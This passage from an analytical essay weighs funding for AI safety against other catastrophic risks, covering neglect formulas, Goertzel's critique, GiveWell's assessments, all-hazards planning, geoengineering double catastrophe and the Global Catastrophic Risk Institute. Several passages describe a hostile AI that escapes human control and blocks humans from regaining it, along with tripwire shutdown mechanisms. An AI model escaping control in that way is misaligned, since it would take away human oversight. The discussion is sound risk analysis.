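However, the size of the advantage is also a reason to doubt it. With a 5% risk and a tractability of 0.01, a gift of $22,000 to AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by five in a million. With seven billion people alive, that would save an expected 35,000 lives at about 63 cents each, without counting future generations. This is so cheap that 0.01 is probably too high. The formula is also least reliable where spending is lowest. Its estimate of the next dollar's value grows without limit as the money already spent approaches zero, but the first dollar in a new field may only pay for finding out that nothing useful can be done yet.

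If tractability is zero, extra money achieves nothing, however neglected the field is. If tractability is very low, the comparison depends on which spending is counted. Assuming the risks are equal and counting only foundation money, extra funding is better spent on nuclear security once AI safety is less than a fourteenth as tractable. Counting the invented $2.2 billion as well lowers that threshold to a thousandth. A critic could easily believe that work on a machine nobody knew how to design was a fourteenth as productive as work on existing weapons, but would have to think it nearly useless to believe it was a thousandth as productive.

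GiveWell thought the source of the money mattered, because governments and foundations have different incentives and constraints. A foundation may also be able to influence how a government spends its much larger budget. If a $1 million grant led the US government to spend 1% of its biosecurity money on something useful instead of something useless, the grant would redirect $50 million. The formula misses this effect. Foundations can have it only in fields where governments already spend a lot, so crowding can sometimes make a field more attractive.

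Asteroid risk was a neglected problem that was also tractable. GiveWell cited an American estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause a possible global catastrophe hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. By 2014 NASA had found 93% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of them was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. That left a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 for the coming century. In AI safety, nobody could count the dangers this way or say what share of them a year's work had dealt with.

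Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, called early asteroid tracking one of the very good buys of the past. They estimated that only about 0.1% of foundation spending went to catastrophic risks other than climate change. By that measure nearly all of these risks were neglected, so neglect alone was not a reason to put AI ahead of the others. When a philanthropist asked what they would do with unlimited money, they named five causes to investigate, among them immigration reform, better forecasting and catastrophic risks as a group. They did not put AI first, but mentioned advanced AI and advanced biological weapons together as possible sources of some of the most significant risks. Shulman had told GiveWell only weeks earlier that AI seemed to pose the larger existential risk, but he did not recommend funding AI safety first.

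### Starting before the danger is visible

The early-start argument is about time rather than money. If safety research takes longer than the warning period, it has to begin before there is any warning. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2050, convincing signs appear in 2040, and the research takes 25 years. Researchers who wait for the signs will finish in 2065, fifteen years too late, so they have to start by 2025 to finish on time.

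Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, which strengthens the case for starting research sooner. By the 2011 Oxford conference's median estimates (10% by 2028 and 50% by 2050), 25 years of research starting in 2025 would have an even chance of coming too late. The same research started in 2010 would finish in 2035, with a 10% to 50% chance of being too late.

One of Yudkowsky's two reasons to expect little warning was that past technological revolutions had usually surprised the people living through them. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

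Yudkowsky's other reason was that an AI might improve itself suddenly after years of slow progress. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the important quantity is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The similar number for an AI is the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. If it is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a chain of about 1,700 on average before the process dies out. If it is 1.0006, the average chain keeps growing until the AI runs out of improvements to make. Researchers might work for years to raise the number from the first value to the second and see nothing dramatic until the end.

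The analogy also shows how good theory can provide a warning. Fermi had calculated almost exactly how large the pile of uranium and graphite had to be for the reaction to sustain itself, so his team could approach that point slowly, with control rods ready. AI researchers had no such calculation, and one reason to start early was to look for one.

Yudkowsky expected the work to take years because he did not think anyone could add friendliness to a finished AI. Researchers had developed the field's most powerful methods, such as neural networks, without friendliness in mind, and nobody could see how a neural network reached its decisions. He compared this to the Y2K problem, when companies had to repair old software at great expense because its programmers had not planned for the year 2000. His nightmare was a world with many powerful, publicly available AI techniques that nobody could use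 to build a friendly AI without redoing three decades of research.

He thought it safer to prepare for a sudden jump than for slow growth. If people prepared for a jump and AI grew slowly, their work would still be useful. If they prepared for slow growth and got a jump, their plans would fail completely. That reasoning holds only if the work done in advance turns out to be useful, and here the institute made a concession. As people get closer to advanced AI, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010, it will become easier to learn how to reduce the risks. They therefore recommended early work whose benefits would build up over time:

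- theoretical designs for programs that can rewrite themselves and keep the same goals;
- studies of whether scientists could safely copy human brains into software;
- models of how AI might develop and go wrong;
- better institutions, including better forecasting and ways for countries to avoid an AI arms race.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field's proposals, collected the objections to an early start. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, among others, considered human-level AI remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on unlikely futures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about AI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts people from more immediate threats. Some writers expected AI to develop slowly enough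 that people could deal with the problem later, when they would know what kind of system they faced.

Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy replied with a comparison to asteroids. Even a high estimate of one civilization-threatening impact every 100,000 years gives a chance of about 0.1% per century, and people generally accept that preventing impacts is worth studying. The chance of human-level AI within a century seemed much higher. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks improbable dangers deserve no study, but a weaker one to Nordmann and Dennett, who worried about what people would neglect in the meantime. It is also limited because astronomers knew what to look for, while early AI safety researchers had to guess.

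Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted that doing nothing could be reasonable if it was too early for any proposal to work. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had a similar worry. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, who would soon co-found the Cambridge centre, told Karnofsky that he would like to see new tools for making AI development safer. His example was the "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts an AI down if it starts to behave abnormally. Tallinn admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

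### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel objected as someone who was trying to build human-level AI himself. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. He was still an adviser there when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which disputed one of the institute's central beliefs. He described the Scary Idea as the belief that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

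Goertzel had looked for a clear written argument for this and not found one, so he assembled one from conversations and scattered posts:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon end up with very different ones.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
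4. Unless the AI has a provably friendly design, that rapid improvement will probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first step plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. He accepted that an AI might improve itself explosively, but he thought this very unlikely until an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent person. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual, giving people years or decades to experiment with early systems and learn what made them safe.

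According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky answered that getting most human values right might not be enough. An AI that respected every human value except novelty could fill the solar system with minds that relive one excellent experience forever. The example shows that an AI could go badly wrong by missing a single value, but not that a real AI would miss one. Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute kept treating possible disasters as likely ones.

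He was right to make that distinction, but it matters more for the Scary Idea than for choosing between causes. If disaster is almost certain, nobody should build advanced AI until someone has proved it safe. The case for funding AI safety first doesn't require disaster to be almost certain. In the table above, AI came out ahead in every row with an extinction risk of only 5%. Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He also accepted part of the remedy argument, since he thought advanced AI might protect people from the dangers of other technologies, including nanotechnology and biotechnology.

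Goertzel's doubts about proof did more damage to the case for funding the institute. A mathematical proof about a physical computer has to assume certain laws of physics, which scientists revise, and he thought "friendliness" was too vague to turn into an exact mathematical goal. He also suspected that any intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build. If he was right, the kind of research the institute favored had almost no chance of progress, and its neglect by others was not enough reason to fund it.

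Goertzel thought people would learn to make AI safe mainly by building early versions and interacting with them. On that view, much of the useful safety work could not begin until such systems existed, so starting decades earlier would gain little. He had an interest in this conclusion, because it meant he should continue his own project. He was also more worried about malicious people using early AI for mass destruction than about an AI escaping control, and a proof of friendliness would do little to prevent such misuse.

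*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opened a public exchange of views between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. It began with a list of points on which they seemed to agree, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

### Karnofsky's assessment of the institute

GiveWell recommended charities to donors, so it had to ask whether an organization would use the next dollar well. Karnofsky, its co-executive director, first answered that question about the Singularity Institute in a June 2010 blog post (GiveWell 2010). He believed AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think giving to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He planned to attend its conference that year and said he was open to changing his mind in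 either direction.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) gave a fuller answer in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He wrote that its claims about the importance of its work were wrong as well as poorly argued, and that the work might increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. He also questioned whether the organization and its staff were suited to the task.

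If Karnofsky was right that the work could increase the risk, its tractability was negative. Neglect would then make matters worse, because diminishing returns mean that the first dollars spent in a field have the largest effect, which in this case would be harmful. This could plausibly happen in a new field. If its only well-known organization argues badly, serious scientists may conclude that the whole subject is foolish. If that organization promotes an unsafe design, there may be nobody else with the expertise to notice.

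Part of the disagreement concerned what Karnofsky and the institute called "tool" AI. GiveWell's 2015 overview describes an agent as a system that identifies possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them and carries out one of the best. A tool lacks this structure. It might analyze scientific papers and suggest experiments, but people would decide what to do. Karnofsky thought it plausible that people would build advanced tools before advanced agents, which could greatly change the situation for anyone preparing for the risks. Work done in 2012 on the goals of self-improving agents might then be of little use, and tools might help people do it better later. This was also an objection to the early-start argument, and Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply to it in 2012.

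Some supporters had argued that the stakes were so high that even a small chance of the institute being right justified funding it. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and pointed out that the institute's own representatives did too. They wanted support only if their arguments were strong and their organization worked well. A more basic problem with the argument is that a tiny chance of causing the disaster, multiplied by 10¹⁶ future lives, gives a huge number, just as a tiny chance of preventing it does. A donor who cannot tell which chance is larger does not know whether the gift does good or harm.

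After reading a draft of the criticism, Muehlhauser wrote that he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted his openness strongly in the institute's favor. GiveWell had accepted that AI was dangerous but turned down the request for money.

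### GiveWell's inquiry of 2013 to 2014

In 2013 GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures began to look more widely at catastrophic risks, in a joint project that they named Open Philanthropy in August 2014. This work included the conversations with Shulman and Baum in the fall of 2013 and the survey of February 2014, which left open whether to fund work on single risks or work across them. Open Philanthropy felt that it understood somewhat better what a donor could achieve on individual risks, but it did not conclude from this that funding work on them was the better choice.

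In June 2014 GiveWell published a provisional ranking of risks by importance, crowdedness and tractability, the three terms of the neglect formula. Alexander Berger, who wrote the post, would have put biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter warming) second and AI third. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two. GiveWell left out nuclear weapons because it thought other foundations already gave them more attention.

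This is the best test of the neglect argument from the period, because people with money to give applied it to many dangers at once. Nuclear weapons ranked lower as a result, as the argument's supporters would have predicted, but AI didn't come first. Geoengineering research was also neglected, with about $10 million a year in identifiable support worldwide. Biosecurity was crowded if one counted the government's $5 billion, but GiveWell knew of only one American foundation working on it, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, and at a fairly low level. The danger was also already present, and many of the people GiveWell spoke to thought the country was badly prepared.

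Berger had doubts about AI because most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen any credible AI researchers publish a rigorous defense of that view, so he suggested paying for one, even if it showed that most researchers were right not to worry.

Karnofsky added in a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify work even with a fairly low probability of having any effect. He had rejected a similar-sounding argument in 2012, when he was assessing a single organization that he thought might do harm. This time he had in mind well-funded, full-time efforts with a lot of input from mainstream computer scientists, and as far as he could see nobody was making any. He wanted to know whether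 that was because experts had good grounds to think no action was needed or because nobody had looked, and he guessed it was the latter.

By August 2015 GiveWell had largely come to share his view. It had approached senior computer scientists and attended a conference on AI risk, looking for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and found the ones it heard largely unconvincing. Many prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter that year calling for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, though GiveWell was unsure how many of them worried about losing control of AI. It concluded that the uncertainty and the size of the stakes favored preparing. Its reading list included a set of replies to skeptics by Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI for GiveWell but had not written them as part of his job there.

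### Whether AI safety is still neglected

The neglect argument becomes weaker as more people accept it. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers working on AI risks. That was more than four times the $2.2 million that the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI had spent together in a year. If researchers had spent it all within a year, on top of that $2.2 million, the value of the next dollar would have fallen to less than a fifth of what it had been, by the formula above. By 2025 Open Philanthropy listed potential risks from advanced AI among its regular grantmaking areas, alongside biosecurity.

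Someone who repeats the argument today therefore can't rely on 2013 budgets. The claim that hardly anyone funds AI safety was fair then but is now out of date. AI safety may still get less money than comparable fields, depending on which fields one compares. If the risks and tractability are equal, AI safety has the advantage over nuclear security only until it receives as much money. Counting only foundation money in the 2014 figures, that point comes at tens of millions of dollars a year. If government money is included, AI safety would need billions a year before it lost its advantage over biosecurity.

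## The case for treating hazards together

Some precautions protect against several hazards at once. A store of grain could feed people after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and nobody has to guess beforehand which will happen. In the arguments for putting AI first, however, AI, nuclear war and disease are separate budget items, so a dollar spent on one is lost to the others. A group with an all-hazards mandate can argue that shared precautions deserve the next dollar, ahead of work on AI or any other single danger.

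An organization that treats hazards together can also argue that catastrophes affect one another, so people who study them one at a time will misjudge some of them. And governments may be more willing to pay for precautions that also help in ordinary disasters.

### All-hazards planning in emergency management

By the 1970s more than 100 American federal departments and agencies had a role in handling disasters. In 1979 the state governors asked President Jimmy Carter to bring this work together, and he merged many of the programs into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency Publication 1* (2010), FEMA's first director, John Macy, saw that preparing for natural disasters had much in common with civil defense, the protection of civilians in war. Under Macy the agency developed an all-hazards approach that used the same systems of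 warning, direction and control for every emergency, from small local ones to war.

The approach rests on the claim that different disasters create similar needs. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for local planners, gives the example of floods, wildfires and leaks of hazardous materials. These differ in speed and extent, but any of them may force a town to evacuate people and open shelters. The town can therefore plan those tasks once, in a base plan, and add a short annex on what is specific to each hazard. If the shared tasks take ten weeks to plan and the specifics of each hazard take two, a base plan with five annexes would take 20 weeks, compared with 60 for five separate plans.

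The annexes matter as much as the base plan, and emergency planners never claimed that one set of preparations would cover every hazard. The 2021 guide has separate annexes for earthquakes, pandemics, cyber incidents and radiological accidents, among others, and FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) already had a chapter on the unique aspects of certain hazards.

Some of the evidence for the approach predates FEMA. In the late 1960s the federal civil defense agency paid the Disaster Research Center, a group of social scientists, to study local civil defense offices. In *Local Emergency Management Agencies*, Quarantelli (1988) recalled that many of these offices hardly believed in their wartime mission, and that the more active ones took a strong interest in natural disasters. He concluded that the government should improve planning for natural disasters first,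 and that this might also help it prepare for war. When he presented this at the Pentagon, the director of civil defense told him that war was the priority, and Quarantelli replied that his results described reality rather than policy.

It is less clear that methods for ordinary disasters work for very large ones. After Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans, Quarantelli argued in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* that catastrophes need partly different planning. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, so people who lost their homes could move in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, so few people there had that option. In a catastrophe, local officials may be dead or cut off, and neighboring towns need help themselves. In a global catastrophe,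 there might be no unaffected country left to send help. Quarantelli still thought some principles might carry over, such as asking people to change their everyday routines as little as possible.

### Baum's list and four catastrophes

Seth Baum of GCRI named eight common measures in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), but he did not rate them for each hazard. The ratings in this table are judgments based on how each disaster would cause damage. "Hostile AI" means a system that has escaped human control and is capable enough to prevent humans from regaining it.

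| Measure | Nuclear winter | Engineered pandemic | Extreme climate change | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger grain stores | Strong: replace lost harvests | Some: feed people while trade stops | Little: the damage lasts too long | None |
| Bunkers | Some, if well stocked | Strong, if closed in time | Little | None |
| Space colonization | Strong, but far off | Strong, but far off | Some, but far off | Little: an AI could follow |
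| Political transparency | Some: fewer misread intentions | Some: earlier news of outbreaks | Some: checks on emissions | Some: checks on AI projects |
| Altruism across borders | Some: shared food | Some: shared vaccines | Some: aid and lower emissions | Little |
| Goodwill between nations | Strong: makes war less likely | Some: joint response | Some: easier treaties | Some: less pressure to race |
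| Energy conservation | Little: less rivalry over fuel | None | Strong | None |
| Local self-sufficiency | Some, but crops still fail | Strong: survives the loss of trade | Some | None |

Grain stores suit nuclear winter best, because smoke would block the sunlight that crops need and then gradually clear. But seven billion people eating about 600 grams of grain a day each would need roughly 1.5 billion tonnes a year, and a nuclear winter could last several years. In answers on an online forum, Baum (2015) recommended a proposal by David Denkenberger of GCRI and Joshua Pearce of Michigan Technological University to make food from trees, other plant matter and fossil fuels when the sun is blocked. Learning how to do this would cost much less than storing several years of food, but people would have to apply the knowledge very quickly.

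The value of a bunker depends partly on conditions outside when people leave it. A disease might die out while they sheltered, but after several decades of extreme warming the climate would be much the same as when they went in. Space colonies would avoid both problems, but Baum told GiveWell that the general consensus was that grain stores or bunkers on Earth would be more cost-effective for at least some decades, and possibly for hundreds of millions of years. By 2015 he was somewhat more favorable to space. A colleague had pointed out that governments were likely to run space programs anyway, so it might be fairly cheap to "piggyback" some protection against catastrophes on them.

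### The AI column

Grain stores, bunkers and self-sufficient villages help people wait for a disaster to pass. They would be less useful against a hostile AI, which would probably grow more capable while people waited.

These measures would be as useful in a war or pandemic caused by weaker AI systems as in any other. They fail only against a system that stays out of control, but the permanence argument depends on that kind of AI catastrophe.

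Goodwill and transparency could still help because they work before the catastrophe. Two governments that trust each other have less reason to rush an unsafe AI into use for fear that the other will do so first. If each can see what the other is building, it can also check whether the other is keeping to an agreement. But engineers would still have to work out how to make a very capable AI safe. A friendly international project could make the same technical mistake as a secret national one, and its main advantage would be having more time to find it.

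Goodwill is also hard to create. An institute with three researchers would struggle to show that it had made two great powers trust each other more, whereas a foundation can buy a thousand tonnes of grain and count the sacks. The common measures most likely to help with AI are therefore among the hardest for a small organization to supply.

When Baum discussed AI with GiveWell, he suggested persuading the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military and had a very large role in AI, to build safety into its robotics programs. He thought this had a reasonable chance of success because the Department of Defense already worried about accidents, though it might prefer more tangible goals to such a speculative risk. This measure, which was not on his common list, was specific to AI, and money spent on it would not have helped anyone survive a nuclear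 winter.

The most serious objection to an all-hazards mandate comes from people who think AI accounts for most existential risk. They will see an organization that promises to cover every danger, but whose most practical shared measures do nothing about the largest one.

An all-hazards organization can still work on AI, just as FEMA's all-hazards plans include annexes for particular hazards. It can fund food research as a common measure and AI safety as a special one. But someone still has to decide how much of the budget goes to AI, so the original question of how to rank it against other risks remains.

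A better reply is that a measure can be worth more than AI safety work without helping against AI at all:

**value of a common measure = the sum, over all hazards, of risk × share of that risk removed**

Suppose a food and shelter program removed 2% of the extinction risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and none of the risk from AI. By the 2008 Oxford estimates (2% for pandemics, 1% for nuclear war, 5% for AI), it would lower the chance of extinction by 0.02 × (2% + 1%), or 0.06 percentage points. AI safety research would have to remove 1.2% of the AI risk to match that for the same money, and in 2013 nobody knew whether it would. These shares are invented, but they show how a program that does nothing about AI could still reduce the total risk of extinction more than AI safety research with the same budget.

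Measures that help against many hazards also protect against dangers that nobody has listed. Stored grain would be useful after any event that ruined harvests, whether or not anyone had predicted it. A donor who pays for AI safety, by contrast, is betting that people will build very capable AI and that today's research will apply to it.

These replies justify spending some money on measures, particularly cheap ones, that address several hazards. They give much weaker support to the idea that AI is one more hazard to be handled with the same tools as the rest.

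### When one catastrophe sets off another

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, gave the most detailed example of a danger that specialists could miss by studying one risk at a time. It starts with a proposed remedy for climate change. Aircraft or other devices would put tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. Compared with cutting emissions, this form of geoengineering looked cheap. Estimates of its cost went as low as several billion dollars a year, and countries could have it working in about ten years. The scenario then unfolds as follows:

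1. Emissions continue and the planet warms. Extreme weather, or signs that an ice sheet is about to collapse, persuades governments to start injecting particles.
2. Temperatures stabilize. Governments keep emitting carbon dioxide, so the amount of warming that the particles hide goes on growing.
3. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Everyone knows that stopping would be dangerous, and nobody stops by choice.
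4. A pandemic or nuclear war causes a collapse so severe that nobody can continue the injections.
5. The hidden warming arrives at about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time of the paper, and hits people who are already struggling to survive.

The fourth step depends on who runs the program. If one country runs it, a local disaster could interrupt it, but other countries could take over, and even those opposed to geoengineering could phase it out slowly. If a broad coalition runs it, a collapse would have to be enormous to interrupt it. Neither world war would have been enough, even counting the 1918 influenza with the first, because each left the United States and other industrial countries with plenty of technical capacity.

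Baum and colleagues then considered how the survivors would eat. After a pandemic, they would probably live in isolated farming regions. As fertilizer and fuel ran out, they would have to farm by hand and their harvests would shrink, but people have farmed that way for thousands of years. Rapid warming would make this much harder. A few very hot days at the wrong time can ruin a crop, and farmers might not know what to plant from year to year. The scientists who could have told them might be dead, and the right seeds might not be available. After a nuclear war, farmers would also have to cope with cooling from the smoke, followed by warming once both the smoke and the particles cleared.

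People in bunkers might do worse than villagers far from the original disaster, because they might not know how to farm when their stored food ran out. This is one reason the paper favored self-sufficient communities, which would also be useful in other catastrophes. The outcome could range from recovery to human extinction. Baum and colleagues called their account exploratory and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a collapsed society would cope with such warming.

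They also derived a rule for deciding whether to use geoengineering. In simplified form, it lowers the risk of permanently losing advanced civilization if:

**chance that climate change alone destroys civilization for good > chance of a catastrophe that civilization would survive by itself, but not together with the sudden warming**

Suppose there is a 10% chance over a century of a collapse large enough to stop the geoengineering injections, and that the sudden warming would turn one in twenty of these collapses from survivable to permanent. Geoengineering would then add a 0.5% chance of permanent collapse, so it is worth the risk only if climate change alone has more than a 0.5% chance of ending civilization for good. If arms control halved the chance of collapse, the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

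The answer depends heavily on the estimate for nuclear war. Baum and colleagues cited one estimate, by Martin Hellman, of a 1% chance per year of war between the United States and Russia. Over a century, that is about a 63% chance. If every such war stopped the injections, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the threshold would rise to about 3%. A climate scientist who knew nothing about nuclear war therefore could not tell whether the world was above or below the threshold.

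The rule ignores any harm to people that does not threaten civilization permanently. Baum and colleagues recognized that this would be hard to accept. If climate change is very unlikely to end civilization, the rule may require people to endure severe warming to avoid a small chance of something worse. They thought future governments might find geoengineering too tempting to refuse, and suggested that not developing the technology at all might be right. They compared this to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the ship before he heard the Sirens.

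Other recommendations were less drastic. Lower emissions would reduce both the warming and the need to offset it. Several regions could keep the ability to inject particles, so that one could continue if another collapsed. Baum also mentioned reflectors in orbit in *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, a Scientific American blog post about the paper. These would be much harder to build but could stay in place during a catastrophe.

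The scenario requires a rather specific collapse, one that stops every capable country from restarting a fairly cheap program yet leaves enough people alive for the warming to matter. Scientists now call the sudden warming "termination shock", and *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes a continuing debate about how serious and how manageable it would be. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, treat geoengineering as a case study in why people should examine whether a remedy could itself cause harm.

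The paper is therefore better evidence for its method than for its forecast. The value of a climate policy can depend on the chance of war, whether or not this particular double catastrophe is likely. Similarly, fear of a rival's military AI could make nuclear war more likely, and a nuclear crisis could push a government to use an AI before testing it properly. An organization that studies only one of these dangers may miss such effects.

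However, the remedy argument is also about a link between risks, so someone who studies all the hazards together could still conclude that AI should come first.

### Precautions that are useful every year

Baum told GiveWell that preparations for global catastrophes would probably win political support more easily if they also helped with common, smaller disasters such as hurricanes and droughts. A politician who funds a food reserve against nuclear winter will probably leave office before anyone uses it. If the reserve also feeds people during droughts, voters can see what they are paying for.

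The history of civil defense gives the claim some support. The local offices that Quarantelli studied did better when they cared about natural disasters. Twenty years later, he reported that in many places, plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear attack had badly damaged the public standing of the agencies that made them. An agency that wants support for preparing for an extreme scenario may therefore do best to start with natural disasters such as floods.

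He also found a problem with the idea that shared planning pays off. By the 1980s local agencies were much better prepared on paper than in the 1960s, but they had the same kinds of difficulty managing actual disasters. This is a reason not to count a plan as a reduction in risk.

A further difficulty is that legislators who fund protection against ordinary disasters will pay only for what those disasters require. If they are worried about drought, they will buy enough grain to cover a bad harvest or two in one region. A hurricane shelter needs supplies for days, while people hiding from a pandemic might need them for a year. An organization that wants the larger version still has to justify the extra cost by the risk of a catastrophe.

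The political argument applies to AI better than the survival measures do. Baum's proposal to DARPA relied on it, since a military that already wanted to prevent accidents with its robots might accept safety research that would also be useful for more capable systems. In 2015, Baum similarly advised that anyone who wanted to reduce the risk from AI should meet AI researchers and funders and find out what they were willing to do. He had been less successful with insurers, and after several conversations about covering global catastrophes, he was fairly sure that they could not do it, because there was no profit in it. Governments were more promising because they did not need to make money.

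### Later versions of the argument

GCRI later borrowed the emergency planners' phrase for the title of a paper, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*. Liu, Lauta and Maas go further in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, arguing that focusing on hazards, the separate causes of a catastrophe, is too narrow and may lead people to dismiss useful policies too early. They also want attention paid to a society's vulnerabilities and to combinations of processes that would each look harmless alone. On this view, it is a mistake to begin by asking whether AI or nuclear war is the greater threat, because the same weakness, such as dependence on a single supply of food or power, might turn either into a catastrophe.

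The COVID-19 pandemic gave this view a practical example. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, the foundation's director, Jens Orback, called for governments to review solutions from a "multi-risk perspective" and stop working on each issue in isolation.

*Managing global catastrophic risks*, a policy series from the Cambridge centre CSER, describes common weaknesses within government. Officials may react slowly to new issues, manage risk badly, lack technical expertise or fail to imagine what could happen, and politicians have little incentive to think about distant problems. Unlike grain or bunkers, correcting these faults would take effect before a catastrophe, so it could help with AI as well as disease. A government with more technical experts could notice a dangerous AI project sooner and understand a warning about it, but making the project safe would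 still require methods that only research on AI could provide.

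## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum argued for studying catastrophic risks together before he had an institute for that work. In 2008 he was a doctoral student in geography at Pennsylvania State University, working on climate change. That July he attended the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, and in October he published a newspaper article titled "Reducing Catastrophic Risk Through Integrative Assessment". According to *Updates* (2026), Baum's log of his own work, he joined the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board in January 2009 and helped organize sessions on catastrophic risk at the Society for Risk Analysis meeting in December 2010.

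Tony Barrett, a specialist in risk and policy analysis, was at the same meeting. Baum recalls in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that GCRI began as a conversation between the two men there. They launched it in 2011.

### Why they started a new institute

When asked in March 2015 why he had not joined an existing institute, Baum replied that he and Barrett had seen none that could work "across all the risks with rigorous risk analysis & risk management methodology". Scientific American's early 2014 profile, *Evaluating the Risk of Events That Could End Civilization*, gives a similar reason, that he had noticed a lack of interdisciplinary research on global catastrophes.

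The claim was reasonable in 2011. The Singularity Institute worked only on AI, Lifeboat was a volunteer network, and the Cambridge centre did not exist yet. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied many risks, but Baum considered it more philosophical than what he and Barrett had in mind. They wanted to apply the risk analysis engineers use for nuclear power plants to threats to civilization. In this kind of analysis, engineers break an accident down into steps, estimate how often each step fails, and combine the estimates.

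GCRI had very little money. The early grants and gifts listed in Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) include an $8,400 donation from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens in 2011–2012 and $8,658 from the Skoll Global Threats Fund in 2012 for a survey of services for social science research on climate change. It had no office, and in 2015 Baum was still its only full-time employee. Others worked part-time, volunteered, or contributed through their university jobs.

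### Research up to 2013

GCRI's early research covered many subjects for such a small group. On climate change, Baum and two colleagues wrote the paper on a geoengineering program that a second catastrophe interrupts. Baum and Timothy Maher examined how survivors of a global catastrophe might adapt and rebuild. Baum and Grant Wilson, a GCRI colleague, wrote about the ethics of bioengineering that people could use for good or harm. Barrett led the work on nuclear war. In 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security gave GCRI $50,000 to analyze catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. Baum later described the project as modeling the risk from synthetic biology, the design of new organisms.

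The institute's first publication was Wilson's paper on using international law to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies, a term people in the field usually took to mean biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. GCRI announced the paper when the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* accepted it. In December 2012, Wilson and Baum also tried to raise money from the public for work on treaties to prevent technological disasters, and early in 2013 Baum published an article giving seven reasons to govern emerging technologies together. Under this approach, the same treaties and regulators would cover AI and other new technologies.

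### A model of inadvertent nuclear war

The most detailed of these projects was a mathematical model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines an inadvertent war as one in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. The model excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorized launches.

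The model follows the American warning system, which they assumed was roughly like the Russian one:

1. A satellite or radar detects what might be a missile launch, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. Most alarms end here.
2. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the launch, the officers call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.
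4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles can prevent a coordinated response.

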